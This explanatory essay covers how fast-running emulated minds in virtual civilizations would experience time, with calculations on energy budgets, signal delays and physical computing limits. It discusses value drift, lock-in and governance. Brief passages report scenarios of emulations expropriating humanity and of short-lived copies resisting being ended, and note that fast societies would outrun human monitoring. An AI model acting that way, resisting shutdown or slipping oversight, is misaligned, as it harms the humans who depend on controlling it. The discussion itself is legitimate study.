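# Subjective time and internal change in long-running virtual civilizations

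## What would it mean for a civilization to look still from outside and change quickly inside?

A virtual civilization is a society of minds running as software in simulated environments. No such society exists. Software minds could run faster or slower than human brains, so a society of fast ones could live through centuries while the people who look after its computers see a few weeks go by. If its size, power use and outward behaviour stayed the same during those weeks, the caretakers might not suspect that anything had happened.

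### Minds that run as software

The members of such a society are usually emulations, software minds that each copy the working structure of a particular human brain. In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, Holden Karnofsky illustrates the idea with a football video game series that simulates a famous player more closely in each edition. He imagines the series continuing until the simulated player jokes with his virtual children and files his virtual taxes just as the real one would. Such a person could hold an office job by email and video call. Programmers could copy him, run him at different speeds, and give him surroundings that don't follow the rules of the physical world.

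Other digital minds would not need to be copied from a human. *The Temporal Singularity* (Spigler, 2018) describes whole societies of artificial agents with general intelligence who live in a simulation because the outside world would be too slow for them to work in.

Karnofsky says that nobody can build a digital person today because neuroscientists know too little about what the brain does, and he acknowledges that the technology may be impossible. Most participants in an expert survey, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), thought that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. Supporters of that view see no evidence that experience requires biology, while doubters say it might. Much of the subject does not depend on who is right. Karnofsky points out that emulations without any consciousness would still do productive work, found communities and try to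 preserve the values they cared about, though how much their history would matter morally is a separate question.

Several writers have suggested why a whole civilization might live this way. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart argued that a universal process of development draws advanced civilizations into ever denser and more efficient "inner space", and finally into something like a black hole. The philosopher Clément Vidal, whose reasoning appears on the site Centauri Dreams, holds that there is more to explore at small scales than at large ones, and that the speed of light is less of an obstacle at small scales. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) argues more simply that people can design virtual worlds as they like, while expansion into the deep sea or space is expensive. Spigler adds that travel between the stars would seem unbearably slow to a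 fast mind.

None of this is a reliable forecast. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021) concedes that little science exists to prove or disprove his belief that life everywhere ends up postbiological. Smart and Spigler also disagree about time. Spigler notes that Smart's civilizations would slow their subjective time by approaching black holes, while the ones Spigler describes would speed theirs up, so a civilization that turns inward would not necessarily change quickly.

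### Two clocks

External time is time as a clock outside the computers measures it. Subjective time is time as the mental activity of the minds inside counts it, so that one subjective year holds as much thought as a human has in a year. The speed-up, written *s*, is the number of subjective years a mind lives through in one external year:

subjective time = *s* × external time

A mind with a speed-up below 1 runs slower than a human. If the speed-up changes, the total subjective time is the sum of the subjective time in each period. For example, ten external days at a speed-up of 1,000 and ten more at 100 make 11,000 subjective days, or about 30 years.

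| Speed-up (*s*) | One external hour holds | One external day holds | One external year holds | 5,000 subjective years take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.6 seconds | 1.4 minutes | 8.8 hours | 5 million years |
| 1 | 1 hour | 1 day | 1 year | 5,000 years |
| 10 | 10 hours | 10 days | 10 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 42 days | 2.7 years | 1,000 years | 5 years |
| 1,000,000 | 114 years | 2,700 years | 1 million years | 1.8 days |

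Recorded human history spans about five thousand years. A civilization running at a million times human speed would live through that much time in about 44 hours, if physics allows that speed. Smaller speedups are already routine. Spigler observes that software agents learning to play Atari games process thousands of frames a second on a desktop computer, while human players see 15 to 60.

Hutter considers a virtual world in which minds and surroundings speed up together, and concludes that nothing would change for its inhabitants except that the outside world, if they could see it, would slow down. They could not detect the speed-up from inside, because doing so requires comparing their clocks with clocks outside.

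Minds in the same civilization can run at different speeds. The economist Robin Hanson calls an emulated mind an "em", and he calls one running at 1,000 times human speed a kilo-em and one running at a thousandth of human speed a milli-em. In one external year, a kilo-em lives a thousand years and a milli-em lives less than nine hours, so "the civilization's subjective time" has to mean the time its typical members experience. The length of a civilization's history also differs from the total time its members experience. If a million minds each live one subjective year, they have a million years of experience between them, but their society is one year older.

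### Hanson's emulation era

Hanson (2016) gives the most detailed picture of such a society in *The Age of Em*. He starts from a single technology, cheap brain emulation, and uses standard physics, economics and social science to work out what a world full of emulations would be like. The emulations live in a few dense, hot cities and spend most of their time in virtual reality. They work long hours for wages that barely cover their hardware, while humans live comfortably on the margins of their society.

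The typical emulation runs at about 1,000 times human speed. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson said that the era might last only a year or two. During those external years, a typical emulation would experience between one and two thousand subjective years. Two thousand years is roughly the time from the early Roman Empire to the present.

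Hanson estimates that an emulation can work usefully for perhaps a subjective century before it must retire to a slower speed, because minds grow inflexible with experience and lose out to younger ones. At the typical speed, a century takes about 37 external days, so ten to twenty careers could follow one another before the era ended. Most emulations would see very little of this turnover, because they are "spurs", copies that do a task lasting a few hours and then end or retire.

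Hanson estimates the length of the era by extrapolating from three earlier ones. Farming brought larger groups and faster growth than foraging, and industry brought larger groups and faster growth still. A similar total number of humans lived in each era. If the pattern continues, the economy of the next era would double in less than a month, and the era would last only a year or two. Because the estimate rests on only three eras, it is more useful as an indication of scale than as a prediction.

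He also needs a number of assumptions:

- Emulations are cheap, and anyone with blank hardware can copy them and choose their speed, at a cost roughly proportional to that speed.
- Markets are competitive and regulation is light.
- Brains remain poorly understood, so that nobody can rework an emulated mind beyond a limited set of tweaks.
- Emulations arrive while other kinds of artificial intelligence are less than halfway to human ability.

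The limit on tweaks matters most here because it keeps the inhabitants recognizably human, so guesses about how their values might change can draw on human history. The assumption about other artificial intelligence looks weak now that machine learning has advanced so much further than brain emulation. If that assumption is wrong, the social detail may not hold, but the arithmetic still does, since digital minds of any origin running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a thousand years in one of ours. One reader, replying to Hanson on his blog Overcoming Bias, called the book's scenario useful to have but unlikely to be very close to what happens.

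Hanson told his interviewer that something else may happen after the era, but "I know not what". He expects humans and retired emulations to care greatly about what follows, because slow retirees can live only as long as the civilization around them holds together. For a retiree running at a thousandth of human speed, the entire era would pass in nine to eighteen hours.

### Stable in what?

Hanson's world also changes quickly on the outside, with an economy that doubles every month and so grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Spigler likewise expects his accelerated civilizations to be conspicuous, moving from the resources of one planet to those of a whole solar system within decades. Hutter is a better source for a society that looks still from outside, because he considers a virtual world with fixed computational resources. He argues that its people would go on producing inventions, fashions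 and art, which would all be software but real to them. The society might also go through sudden transitions, or collapse, without any change in its computing power.

If a civilization ran at Hanson's clock speed on Hutter's fixed hardware, its members could live through a thousand years of invention and quarrelling in one calendar year, while the machine hall that housed them looked the same in December as it had in January.

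Calling that civilization "stable" is incomplete without saying which variable is stable. Formation Research, which studies how features of the world become permanent, includes the variable in its definition of lock-in. In *What is Lock-In?*, a feature *x* is locked in if it stays constant from a time *t*₁ to a much later time *t*₂, within error bounds that researchers choose case by case. The Great Wall of China counts as locked in, even though not every brick is still where the builders put it. To apply this definition to values, researchers first need a measurable proxy for them.

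External stability means that what outsiders can observe stays constant, such as the civilization's size, power use, emissions and behaviour towards others. Internal stability means that the values, institutions and balance of power among the minds inside stay constant. Much of what outsiders can observe belongs to the substrate (the physical computers with their power supply and cooling) and the maintenance layer (the systems that run the substrate and control what the virtual society may do to it). A well-designed maintenance layer could keep the power draw flat whether the society inside was flourishing or fighting a civil war.

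A civilization could also change outside while staying stable inside, for example by spreading through one star system after another under a constitution that nobody ever amends. Another could change very little inside or out. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) mentions minds that hibernate into the distant future, when a colder universe would let them carry out more computation. Smart would expect the inside of an active civilization to settle down too. In his view, developing systems become more regulated and predictable as they grow more complex, as adults are more predictable than children. The analogy is loose, since nobody has shown that civilizations have a life cycle, and Smart himself says that old organisms become so stable that they turn brittle and fail.

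Formation Research does not specify which clock should measure the interval from *t*₁ to *t*₂, and for a fast society the choice changes the conclusion. Suppose a constitution lasts ten external years in a society running 1,000 times faster than the outside world. Outsiders would consider it young, but for the inhabitants it would be ten thousand years old, twice the age of human writing.

Having stayed constant for a long time is also a weaker condition than lock-in as most authors use the word. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher whose definition Formation Research follows, calls a property locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. A constitution that has lasted only because it happened not to face a crisis has been stable so far but is not locked in.

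### Kinds of internal change

"Change inside" can mean several things, and the differences affect both how likely a change is and whether anyone should regret it.

*Value drift* occurs when individuals or a society change their aims in ways their earlier selves would not have endorsed. For example, emulations might found a virtual state on a promise to protect the humans outside. After three hundred subjective years of small compromises, but under four months for those humans, the founders' successors might treat the promise as a quaint custom. The founders would have objected, but perhaps none of them still runs fast enough to do so.

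*Change through reflection* can move people's values just as far, but with their consent. Karnofsky gives an example in Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. A digital person could make copies of herself, some temporary and sped up, to study a question such as what she wants in life and why, and then read their summaries. If the summaries change her mind, her values have not drifted, because she chose this method and would choose it again.

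The line between drift and reflection is less clear than the definitions suggest. Each generation may approve the next small change in values even though the founders would have rejected the total change. Whether this is drift or reflection then depends on whose approval counts. Someone who saw only the starting and final values could not tell which process had led from one to the other.

*Shifts of power between groups* do not require anyone to change their mind. Suppose that in a society of 1,000 minds, 600 want one policy and 400 want another. If each of the 400 makes two copies of itself and the 600 make none, the minority becomes a majority of 1,200 to 600. Hanson expects something like this to be a regular feature of emulation politics. All the copies of one original human form a clan, and shifting coalitions of clans may dominate firms and cities, causing a great deal of lobbying and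 upheaval.

Hutter goes further and argues that minds that want computing resources will tend to get more of them than minds that want other things, and will spread until the society consists mainly of minds whose goal is to compete for resources. On this account, the population's values change because its membership changes. A safeguard that froze each mind's values would prevent both drift and reflection within that mind, but it would not stop the population's values from changing in this way.

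Two questions remain about a civilization that looks still. The first is how much can happen inside it in an external year, and whether a longer history would bring more conflict and more change of values or only more of the same. The second is how much an outside observer could learn about any of it. Spigler thinks that even moderate speed-ups would make events in a simulation difficult to track. Hutter pictures outsiders replaying their recordings in slow motion and falling further behind. Eventually their instruments could no longer keep up, and they could monitor only coarse statistical and thermodynamic properties of the machine.

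## How much subjective history fits into an external year, and how large can a fast society be?

### How fast a mind could run

A mind can run only as fast as its parts change state, and the parts of a brain are slow. When one neuron signals to another, molecules drift across the gap between them, which takes roughly 0.5 to 1 millisecond according to the forum post *Digital brains beat biological ones because diffusion is too slow*. Anders Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), a survey of how fast computers could become and how that would affect society, reports that semiconductor and optical devices can switch in about a picosecond, a trillionth of a second.

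Switches are therefore up to a billion times faster than synapses, but an emulation would gain less than that, because a synapse does much more in a millisecond than a switch does in a picosecond. The software has to calculate what each neuron would do next, and some of the steps must be done one after another. If simulating one millisecond of brain activity takes a thousand picosecond steps in a row, the mind runs a million times faster than a human, but only a thousand times faster if it takes a million steps.

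Extra processors do not shorten a sequence in which each step needs the result of the one before. Sandberg contrasts adding up a long list of numbers, which many processors can share by summing pairs and then pairs of sums, with computing the paths of three bodies that attract one another, which has to be done step by step. The work of simulating a brain at any one moment is easy to divide among processors, since billions of neurons work at once, but each moment of thought depends on the last. Past a certain point, more hardware can support more minds without making any one of them faster.

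Signal delays inside the computer also limit how fast an emulation can run. Circuit boards carry signals at about half the speed of light, roughly a million times faster than nerve fibres, which carry them at no more than about 120 metres a second. An emulation on a computer the size of a head could therefore run about a million times faster than a human before its internal signals began to arrive late. Hanson likewise estimates that the cost of running an emulation stays roughly proportional to its speed up to at least a million times human speed. A million is a reasonable high figure to use in calculations, though nobody has built an emulation to test it.

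The physical limits are higher still. Sandberg explains that a computer that works by rearranging molecules would start to break up above about 10¹⁵ transitions a second, because faster transitions take more energy than chemical bonds can withstand. He puts present computers about five orders of magnitude below that limit. Light covers only 300 nanometres in 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, so parts that exchanged signals at that pace would have to fit into a space smaller than a bacterium, which is too small for a whole mind.

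In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how fast quantum mechanics would allow a computer to run, leaving aside engineering constraints. A system with average energy *E* needs at least π*ħ*/2*E* seconds to move from one distinguishable state to another, where *ħ* is Planck's reduced constant, so it can perform at most 2*E*/π*ħ* operations a second. For a one-kilogram computer using all its mass-energy, the limit is about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. If, for illustration, a mind needed 10²⁰ operations per subjective second, such a computer could run about 5 × 10³⁰ minds at human speed.

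Lloyd doesn't claim that anyone could build a computer that reaches his bound. Sandberg compares the matter inside such a computer to a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang. Ordinary computers, by contrast, lock up nearly all their energy in the mass of their parts. A civilization would be limited by the size of its power supply long before it reached Lloyd's bound.

### The energy budget

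One feature of Lloyd's result does apply to ordinary machines. Dividing a fixed amount of energy among more logic gates slows each gate but leaves the total number of operations unchanged. Populations of software minds face a similar trade-off between size and speed.

Suppose that one subjective second of one mind costs *e* joules. A mind with speed-up *s* lives through *s* subjective seconds in each external second, so it uses *s* × *e* joules. A population of *N* such minds needs a power supply *P* of

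*P* = *N* × *s* × *e*

and therefore

*N* × *s* = *P* / *e*

For a fixed power supply and efficiency, population times speed-up is constant. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 20 joules per subjective second is a natural starting value for *e*. One gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, then supports fifty million minds at human speed, or fifty at a million times human speed.

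| Speed-up (*s*) | History in one external year | Population on 1 GW at 20 joules per subjective second | Population on 1 GW at 0.02 joules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 50 million | 50 billion |
| 1,000 | 1,000 years | 50,000 | 50 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 million years | 50 | 50,000 |

In every row of the 20-joule column, the inhabitants together experience fifty million years of life per external year. At human speed, a population of fifty million lives through one year, while at a million times human speed, a population of fifty lives through a million years. It is doubtful that fifty people could sustain a civilization, so at the efficiency of a human brain, a gigawatt is too little for a society that is both populous and extremely fast.

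The 0.02-joule column uses a figure implied by Keith Henson's *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* (2012). Henson allows 20 kilowatts for a mind that runs a million times faster than a human. That is only a thousand times the power a brain uses, so he assumes hardware a thousand times more efficient than the brain.

Planners could also start from the society they want and calculate the efficiency they need. A town of ten thousand minds at a million times human speed, on one gigawatt, needs *e* to be 0.1 joules or less. That figure has to cover the minds and everything else the town uses, including cooling, storage, backups and the simulated surroundings.

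A civilization's rate of history can change even if its power use stays constant. It could double its speed by halving its population, or it could find better software. Sandberg notes that improvements in algorithms have often brought 50 to 100 percent of the gains from hardware progress. Every reduction in *e* allows more minds or more speed on the same power.

### Why reversible computing favours slower minds

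How far *e* could fall depends partly on a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer discovered. Erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* releases at least *k* × *T* × ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Lloyd explains that the laws of motion never destroy information, so the contents of an erased bit must move either to another part of the memory or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

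Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing a bit at about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, so twenty joules is enough for roughly 7 × 10²¹ erasures. Nobody knows how many erasures a mind requires, but if 10¹⁶ per subjective second were enough, the minimum energy would be about 0.00003 joules per subjective second, and one gigawatt could run some 35 million minds at a million times human speed. Landauer's principle therefore leaves ample room for large, fast societies, though engineering limits may be much tighter.

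The principle applies only to operations that lose information. Lloyd points out that the mathematician John von Neumann was wrong to speculate that every logical operation must release heat. A NOT operation turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees the output can recover the input, and in principle the operation releases no heat. An AND operation loses information because an output of 0 fits three different pairs of inputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could carry out any computation using only reversible operations.

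The saving requires slower computation. Krauss and Starkman explain in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that a computer can make its heat per computation arbitrarily small only if it stays in contact with a heat bath and has arbitrarily long to finish. Running it faster pushes it out of equilibrium with its surroundings, which generates heat.

A simple model has the energy per step rise in proportion to speed, so that *e* = *b* × *s* for some constant *b*. The budget then becomes

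*N* × *s* = *P* / (*b* × *s*)

With reversible computing, total experience depends on speed. A civilization that ran ten times slower could run a hundred times as many minds on the same power and get ten times as much subjective life in total. Those minds would need a hundred times as much hardware, which limits how slowly it is worth running them. Running faster lowers the hardware cost of each subjective second, because each machine delivers more seconds, but raises the energy cost. In this model, the total cost is lowest where the two costs are equal. Hanson expects much the same balance in his emulation society, whose members spend about as much on renting reversible hardware as on energy and cooling.

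Two reversible minds that talk to each other would also have to cooperate. Each message leaves information in the recipient's machine, so neither machine can undo its steps alone. Hanson expects the two to coordinate and reverse their messages later, within an agreed period. Permanently erasing anything would still release the heat required by Landauer's principle.

### Running slowly

Running minds slowly saves energy, and a civilization that cared mainly about lasting could slow down a great deal. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Katja Grace, AI Impacts, 2015) describes how Hanson estimated the slowest speed that would make economic sense. A mind running at half speed needs half the computation per external second but just as much storage for its memories, so slowing down further saves little once storage is the main cost.

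Hanson concluded from the relative prices of memory and computation that the slowest emulations would run at between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻⁶ of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10⁻¹⁰. This assumes that the ratio between the two prices stays roughly the same as it is now. A civilization of minds that had run at the middle speed since the beginning of the universe would have a little over one subjective year of history. The full range of speeds gives histories from about an hour to 14,000 years. (Grace puts the upper end at a thousand years, which is too low for her own figures.)

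Could a civilization slow down further and further and so live for ever? In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that it could, even with a finite store of energy, in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. He assumed that minds depend on structure and not on a particular material. He also proposed that a copy of a creature built to work at half the temperature would think at half the speed and notice no difference. Subjective time then accumulates in proportion to temperature:

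subjective time ∝ ∫ *T* d*t*

Power use falls faster, with the square of the temperature, because the creature has fewer thoughts per external second and each thought also releases less heat:

energy used ∝ ∫ *T* ² d*t*

If the temperature falls in proportion to 1/*t*, the first integral grows without limit, while the second approaches a finite total. The creature would have endless thoughts, spaced further and further apart, on a finite supply of energy.

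Dyson found a flaw in this simple version. The maximum rate at which a creature can radiate heat falls with the cube of its temperature, so below some temperature it can no longer shed the heat from even a very slow metabolism. He proposed that the civilization hibernate between periods of activity, continuing to radiate heat into space while it slept, and spend an ever smaller share of its time awake.

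With the schedule Dyson chose, total subjective time grows as the fourth root of the universe's age, so the universe must become ten thousand times older for the civilization's subjective age to increase tenfold. He calculated that a society as complex as present humanity could live forever in this way on about as much energy as the sun radiates in eight hours.

Krauss and Starkman replied that no civilization can have infinite subjective time. They attacked the plan at several points:

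- If a cosmological constant drives the expansion of the universe, space has a faint background temperature that never falls. A civilization cannot cool below it without spending energy on refrigeration, so each thought has a minimum cost and a finite supply buys a finite number of thoughts.
- Hibernation needs an alarm clock. The clock uses energy, and over unlimited time it will eventually break while everyone who could repair it is asleep.
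- A civilization can gather only a finite amount of matter, so it has a finite memory. To think new thoughts it must erase old ones, and erasing costs energy.

They accepted that a civilization could compute without erasing anything, but it would only be reshuffling the same data, and they did not think this deserved to be called life.

*The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports Dyson's answer that his core argument survives if analog computers replace digital ones. An analog memory stores information in a continuous quantity. Dyson had suggested the angle between two stars, which can hold more information the more precisely it is measured. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* argues that life could last indefinitely in some universes whose expansion accelerates, and disputes Krauss and Starkman's claim that quantum mechanics rules out Dyson's scheme in general. It accepts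 that life could not last indefinitely under a true cosmological constant. The outcome depends on what drives the acceleration and on whether a mind could work in conditions no experiment has approached.

Some theorists have proposed that an infinite amount of thought could fit into a finite external time. *The Beginning and the End* quotes the physicist David Deutsch on "omega-point" models, in which the universe collapses and the number of possible computational steps has no limit. Dyson had considered a collapsing universe and concluded that biological clocks could not speed up fast enough. The observed acceleration of the universe's expansion also makes a collapse look unlikely.

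Even on Krauss and Starkman's view, the limits are remote. They estimate that expanding universes contain enough energy for beings with a metabolism like ours to exist for more than 10⁵⁰ years. But a civilization's external age is a poor guide to how much has happened in it. In a Dyson civilization, for example, each subjective century would take more external time than the one before.

### Signal delay

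No improvement in hardware makes light travel faster. Sandberg observes that communication, unlike computation, has already come close to its physical limit. A mind that thinks faster has to wait longer, by its own clock, for a message to arrive:

subjective delay = *s* × distance / speed of light

| Distance | Light takes | Delay at *s* = 1,000 | Delay at *s* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | 0.1 microseconds | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds |
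| Earth's diameter | 43 milliseconds | 43 seconds | 12 hours |
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 21 minutes | 15 days |
| One astronomical unit (Earth to the Sun) | 8.3 minutes | 5.8 days | 16 years |

These delays are for a one-way signal travelling in a straight line through empty space, so getting a reply takes at least twice as long. Real networks are slower because cables follow the surface of the planet and light travels through optical fibre at about 70 percent of its speed in a vacuum.

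At a million times human speed, two speakers can be about 30 metres apart if they tolerate a subjective delay of a tenth of a second each way. Hanson says that emulations can meet comfortably in virtual reality if signal delays are shorter than their reaction times, and gives a maximum distance of 15 kilometres at 1,000 times human speed. His figure fits a delay of a tenth of a second for the round trip. By that standard, the limit at a million times human speed would be 15 metres, so a society that fast could hold ordinary conversations only inside one building.

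In his article, Henson allows at most two subjective seconds for a signal's round trip, so everyone in a population running at a million times human speed must be within 300 metres of everyone else. He pictures the minds as ten-centimetre cubes, one layer deep, on the surface of a sphere in the deep ocean. About 28 million would fit, using some 540 gigawatts in total, and each would need a litre of cooling water a second. Because the minds cover only a surface, the largest possible community shrinks a hundredfold each time its speed increases tenfold. If engineers could fill the whole volume and still cool it, the same increase in speed would shrink the community a thousandfold.

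For a civilization with one gigawatt, energy is the tighter limit. Even at Henson's efficiency, it could run only 50,000 minds at this speed, and they would fit on a sphere 30 metres across. Cooling them would take 50 cubic metres of water a second, the flow of a small river.

Henson expects faster societies to break into separate cultures of this size, much as the Roman Empire broke up partly because its communications failed. The forum post *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* generalizes the idea, arguing that cultures diverge when messages are slow relative to the speed of thought and converge when they are fast. It argues that the modern world has begun to converge because a signal now crosses it in 200 to 300 milliseconds. To minds running a million times faster, the same delay would feel like two or three days.

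Hanson disagreed with Henson in the blog post *Henson On Ems*. He doubted that emulations would choose such speeds, because a mind a million times faster should cost a million times more to run. He also pointed out that people had integrated cultures when messages took weeks, and that many cultures exist today although everyone can talk almost without delay. He thought emulations might have a unit of organization at the scale of easy conversation, but that important dealings would happen at larger scales.

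Hanson's historical point is convincing, and it suggests a looser limit. If a culture can hold together when messages take two weeks, a society running at a million times human speed could span about 360,000 kilometres, nearly the distance to the Moon. One that covered the Earth would have message delays no worse than those of a country with next-day post. Its inhabitants could share laws, markets and news, but those far apart could not converse in real time.

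The argument fails at larger distances. Two groups on opposite sides of the Earth's orbit would wait 63 subjective years for a reply. They could read each other's history, but neither could take part in the other's politics. A language or a law could change greatly between a question and its answer. At 1,000 times human speed, the same reply would take about 23 subjective days, and the groups could remain one society.

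Limited bandwidth also divides a fast society. For minds running at a million times human speed, a cable carries a millionth as many bits per subjective second as it does per external second. Sandberg notes that people already produce data faster than networks can move it, so it makes sense to let data accumulate locally. He also applies the economist Paul Krugman's theory of interstellar trade to fast computing. In that theory, traders can equalize interest rates between distant places, but prices need not be equal. Two parts of a fast civilization could differ in knowledge and price levels even if neither had decided to secede.

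### Rebellious provinces

Distance also weakens government. Sandberg argues that an empire cannot function if a province can rebel and dig in before the capital's army arrives. Faster thinking makes this worse because the rebels can plan and organize sooner in external time, while news still travels at the speed of light.

Suppose a province needs one subjective year to seize its own computers and secure them against interference. At a million times human speed, the centre has about 32 external seconds to hear of the rebellion and respond. A centre on the other side of the Earth can respond in time with a command, such as an order to cut the province's power, because the news and the command together take well under a second, even through cables that follow the surface. A repair crew or soldiers would arrive too late. If the centre is one astronomical unit away, the news alone takes more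 than eight minutes to reach it, and by then the rebels have had sixteen years to prepare.

Sandberg mentions the traditional solution of giving power to local governors who can act quickly. He warns that an organization that cannot do this will hold its faster parts back and give them a reason to break away. But a governor strong enough to put down a rebellion could also lead one. Delay can cause trouble even when governors are loyal, because a controller working from old information tends to overcorrect. A distant government might therefore keep responding to problems that have already passed.

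### Unequal speeds

A difference in speed has much the same effect as distance, even between two minds in the same room. If a mind running at a million times human speed asks a human caretaker a question and the caretaker takes one second to begin answering, the mind waits more than eleven days. If the caretaker needs an hour to replace a failed part, the mind waits 114 years.

Minds that differ less in speed could still talk, but Sandberg points out that the slowest participant sets the pace of a conversation, so fast minds would prefer to deal with each other and leave slow ones out. Hanson expects speeds in his emulation society to clump at a few standard levels, each about eight times faster than the one below. In the time that minds at one level live through a year, minds two levels up would live through about 64 years. Cities may divide into districts by speed, with many of the faster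 minds near the centre.

Hanson thinks these speed levels would become social classes. Managers would run faster than their workers so that each could supervise more people, and strong central rule would be easier if leaders ran faster than their subjects. Those who ran faster would also have more wealth and influence, and so higher status.

Votes would be hard to share out fairly. Hanson says that one vote per emulation works badly. One obvious reason is that a minority could easily copy itself into a majority. He considers votes weighted by speed feasible but notes that they would require intrusive monitoring. Under the energy budget, weighting by speed would give each faction votes in proportion to the computing power it uses. A faction could then gain votes by buying more computing power, but not by splitting what it has among more copies.

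Competition might push speeds higher than anyone would otherwise choose. Sandberg explains that people in an ordinary market stop paying for extra speed when it costs more than it brings in, but they keep paying if the fastest competitor takes everything. His example is high-frequency trading, where automated traders cut their reaction times from seconds to milliseconds between the turn of the century and 2010. He cites claims that a one-millisecond advantage is worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In 2013 oil prices jumped after the Israeli military tweeted about the 1973 Yom Kippur War, because trading programs reacted before anyone had checked what the tweet meant. Those programs were far simpler than minds, but minds would also face pressure to act before checking.

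### Keeping a fast society together

The simplest way to limit delay is to stay small. A society in one building could have conversation, common news and quick government even at a million times human speed. But it could not grow much without slowing down or spreading out, and one fire or flood could destroy it.

A common speed cap would deal with inequality and allow a larger territory. Governments can already impose similar limits; Sandberg mentions deliberate delays on stock markets to stop high-frequency trading. A virtual civilization could enforce a cap more easily, because the maintenance layer controls the hardware and could limit how much computation each mind receives. A rule that relied on goodwill would be weak, since anyone who broke it during a dispute would have more time to think than their opponents. Capping the speedup at 1,000 would also cut the subjective history in an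 external year from a million years to a thousand.

Automatic safeguards can react at any speed, but they detect only what their designers foresaw. Sandberg discusses the circuit breakers that halt trading when prices or volumes move too far. Such a rule works well if it triggers whenever there is danger and only then. Otherwise it raises false alarms or misses a new kind of crisis, and people may trust it more than they should.

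The remaining choice is to have overseers who run as fast as the minds they oversee. Sandberg says that if controller and controlled speed up together, nothing changes between them. Fast overseers would also have plenty of time to deal with the outside world. He notes that a nuclear missile would take about five minutes to fly between Islamabad and Delhi, which gives humans very little time to deliberate. An overseer running at a million times human speed would experience those five minutes as nine and a half years.

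An overseer running at a million times human speed and using 20 joules per subjective second would take up a fiftieth of a one-gigawatt supply. Overseers would also live through as much history as everyone else in the fast society, with the same opportunities to make friends, form factions and change their minds. Hanson estimates that emulated minds would have to retire within a few subjective centuries. At this speed a century passes in 53 minutes, so the human caretakers would have to trust a new generation of overseers every few hours.

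## Does more subjective time bring more change?

Fast minds fit many generations into one human year, so a danger that each generation could reasonably ignore may still be serious for the humans outside. The economist Bryan Caplan raised this objection to Hanson's account of the emulation era in a review on Econlib (2016). Hanson hopes emulations would let humans keep their wealth, since both groups would depend on the same legal and financial systems. Caplan replied that even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%.

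### A small risk, repeated

The risk reaches Caplan's 40% only if about a hundred generations pass in a human year. At Hanson's typical speed of 1,000 times human speed, forty generations of 25 years pass in a human year, and the risk is 18%. If a generation lasts as long as one of Hanson's century-long careers, only ten pass and the risk is 5%, which is still high for a single year.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that he had offered a reasonable hope with few guarantees, but he didn't dispute the arithmetic. Caplan asked in a rejoinder on Econlib whether his own argument was wrong and, if so, why. Caplan doubts the danger would arise, because he expects people to emulate only the most docile workers.

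The same arithmetic applies to conflicts among the emulations. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, suggests that rival cities, fast and slow minds, or rich and poor clans might fight each other. It also doubts that short-lived copies would accept being ended, though they would have little computing time to plan a revolt.

The simplest way to formalize the argument is a constant hazard, which means that every subjective year carries the same risk *h* of an upheaval, whatever happened before. Over *t* external years at speed-up *s*,

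chance of at least one upheaval = 1 − e^(−*h* × *s* × *t*)

Suppose that *h* is 1 in 10,000. Over ten external years, a society at human speed has a 0.1% chance of an upheaval. A society running 1,000 times faster lives through 10,000 subjective years in that time, and its chance is 63%. At a million times human speed, the chance reaches 63% in less than four external days.

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same constant-hazard model to AI agents. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggests treating a constant hazard as a baseline, because any other model implies that the risk changes systematically over time. For a virtual civilization, there are reasons to expect the risk to rise over time and reasons to expect it to fall.

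Caplan argues on Econlib that within a few generations the emulations would have a separate identity and few social ties to humans, which would make violence between the groups more likely.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether advanced AI could make institutions last for millions of years, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give a reason why the rate of change might fall. They agree that faster thinking would speed up wars and shifts of power, so humans might see a great deal of turmoil in one year. But they expect this prospect to give human leaders a strong motive to invest in stability, perhaps enough to secure it for a few decades at first and for centuries later.

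The trend matters more than the starting risk. If *h* begins at 1 in 10,000 and halves every thousand subjective years, the total risk never exceeds about 13%, however long the society lasts and however fast it runs.

### Which clock each cause follows

Treating the risk per subjective year as constant also assumes that the causes of upheaval speed up along with the minds. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, and Finnveden and his co-authors list the main causes of change in past societies. They do not say which of these causes would speed up with the minds, so the second column of the table is an inference from how each cause works.

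| Cause of change | Time it follows | Could a virtual society remove it? | Does it end at technological maturity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing and succession | Subjective, if minds wear out with experience | Largely | Not automatically |
| Population turnover | Neither; it depends on rules for copying and retirement | Yes, by fixing its membership | No |
| New technology | Subjective for design, external for physical experiments | Only by stopping research | Yes |
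| New ideas | Subjective | Only by restricting inquiry | No |
| Rebellion | Subjective | Largely, with loyal guards and close monitoring | No |
| Natural events | External | Largely, with copies in several places | No, but better technology reduces the damage |
| Outside attack | The attacker's own time | Not on its own | No |

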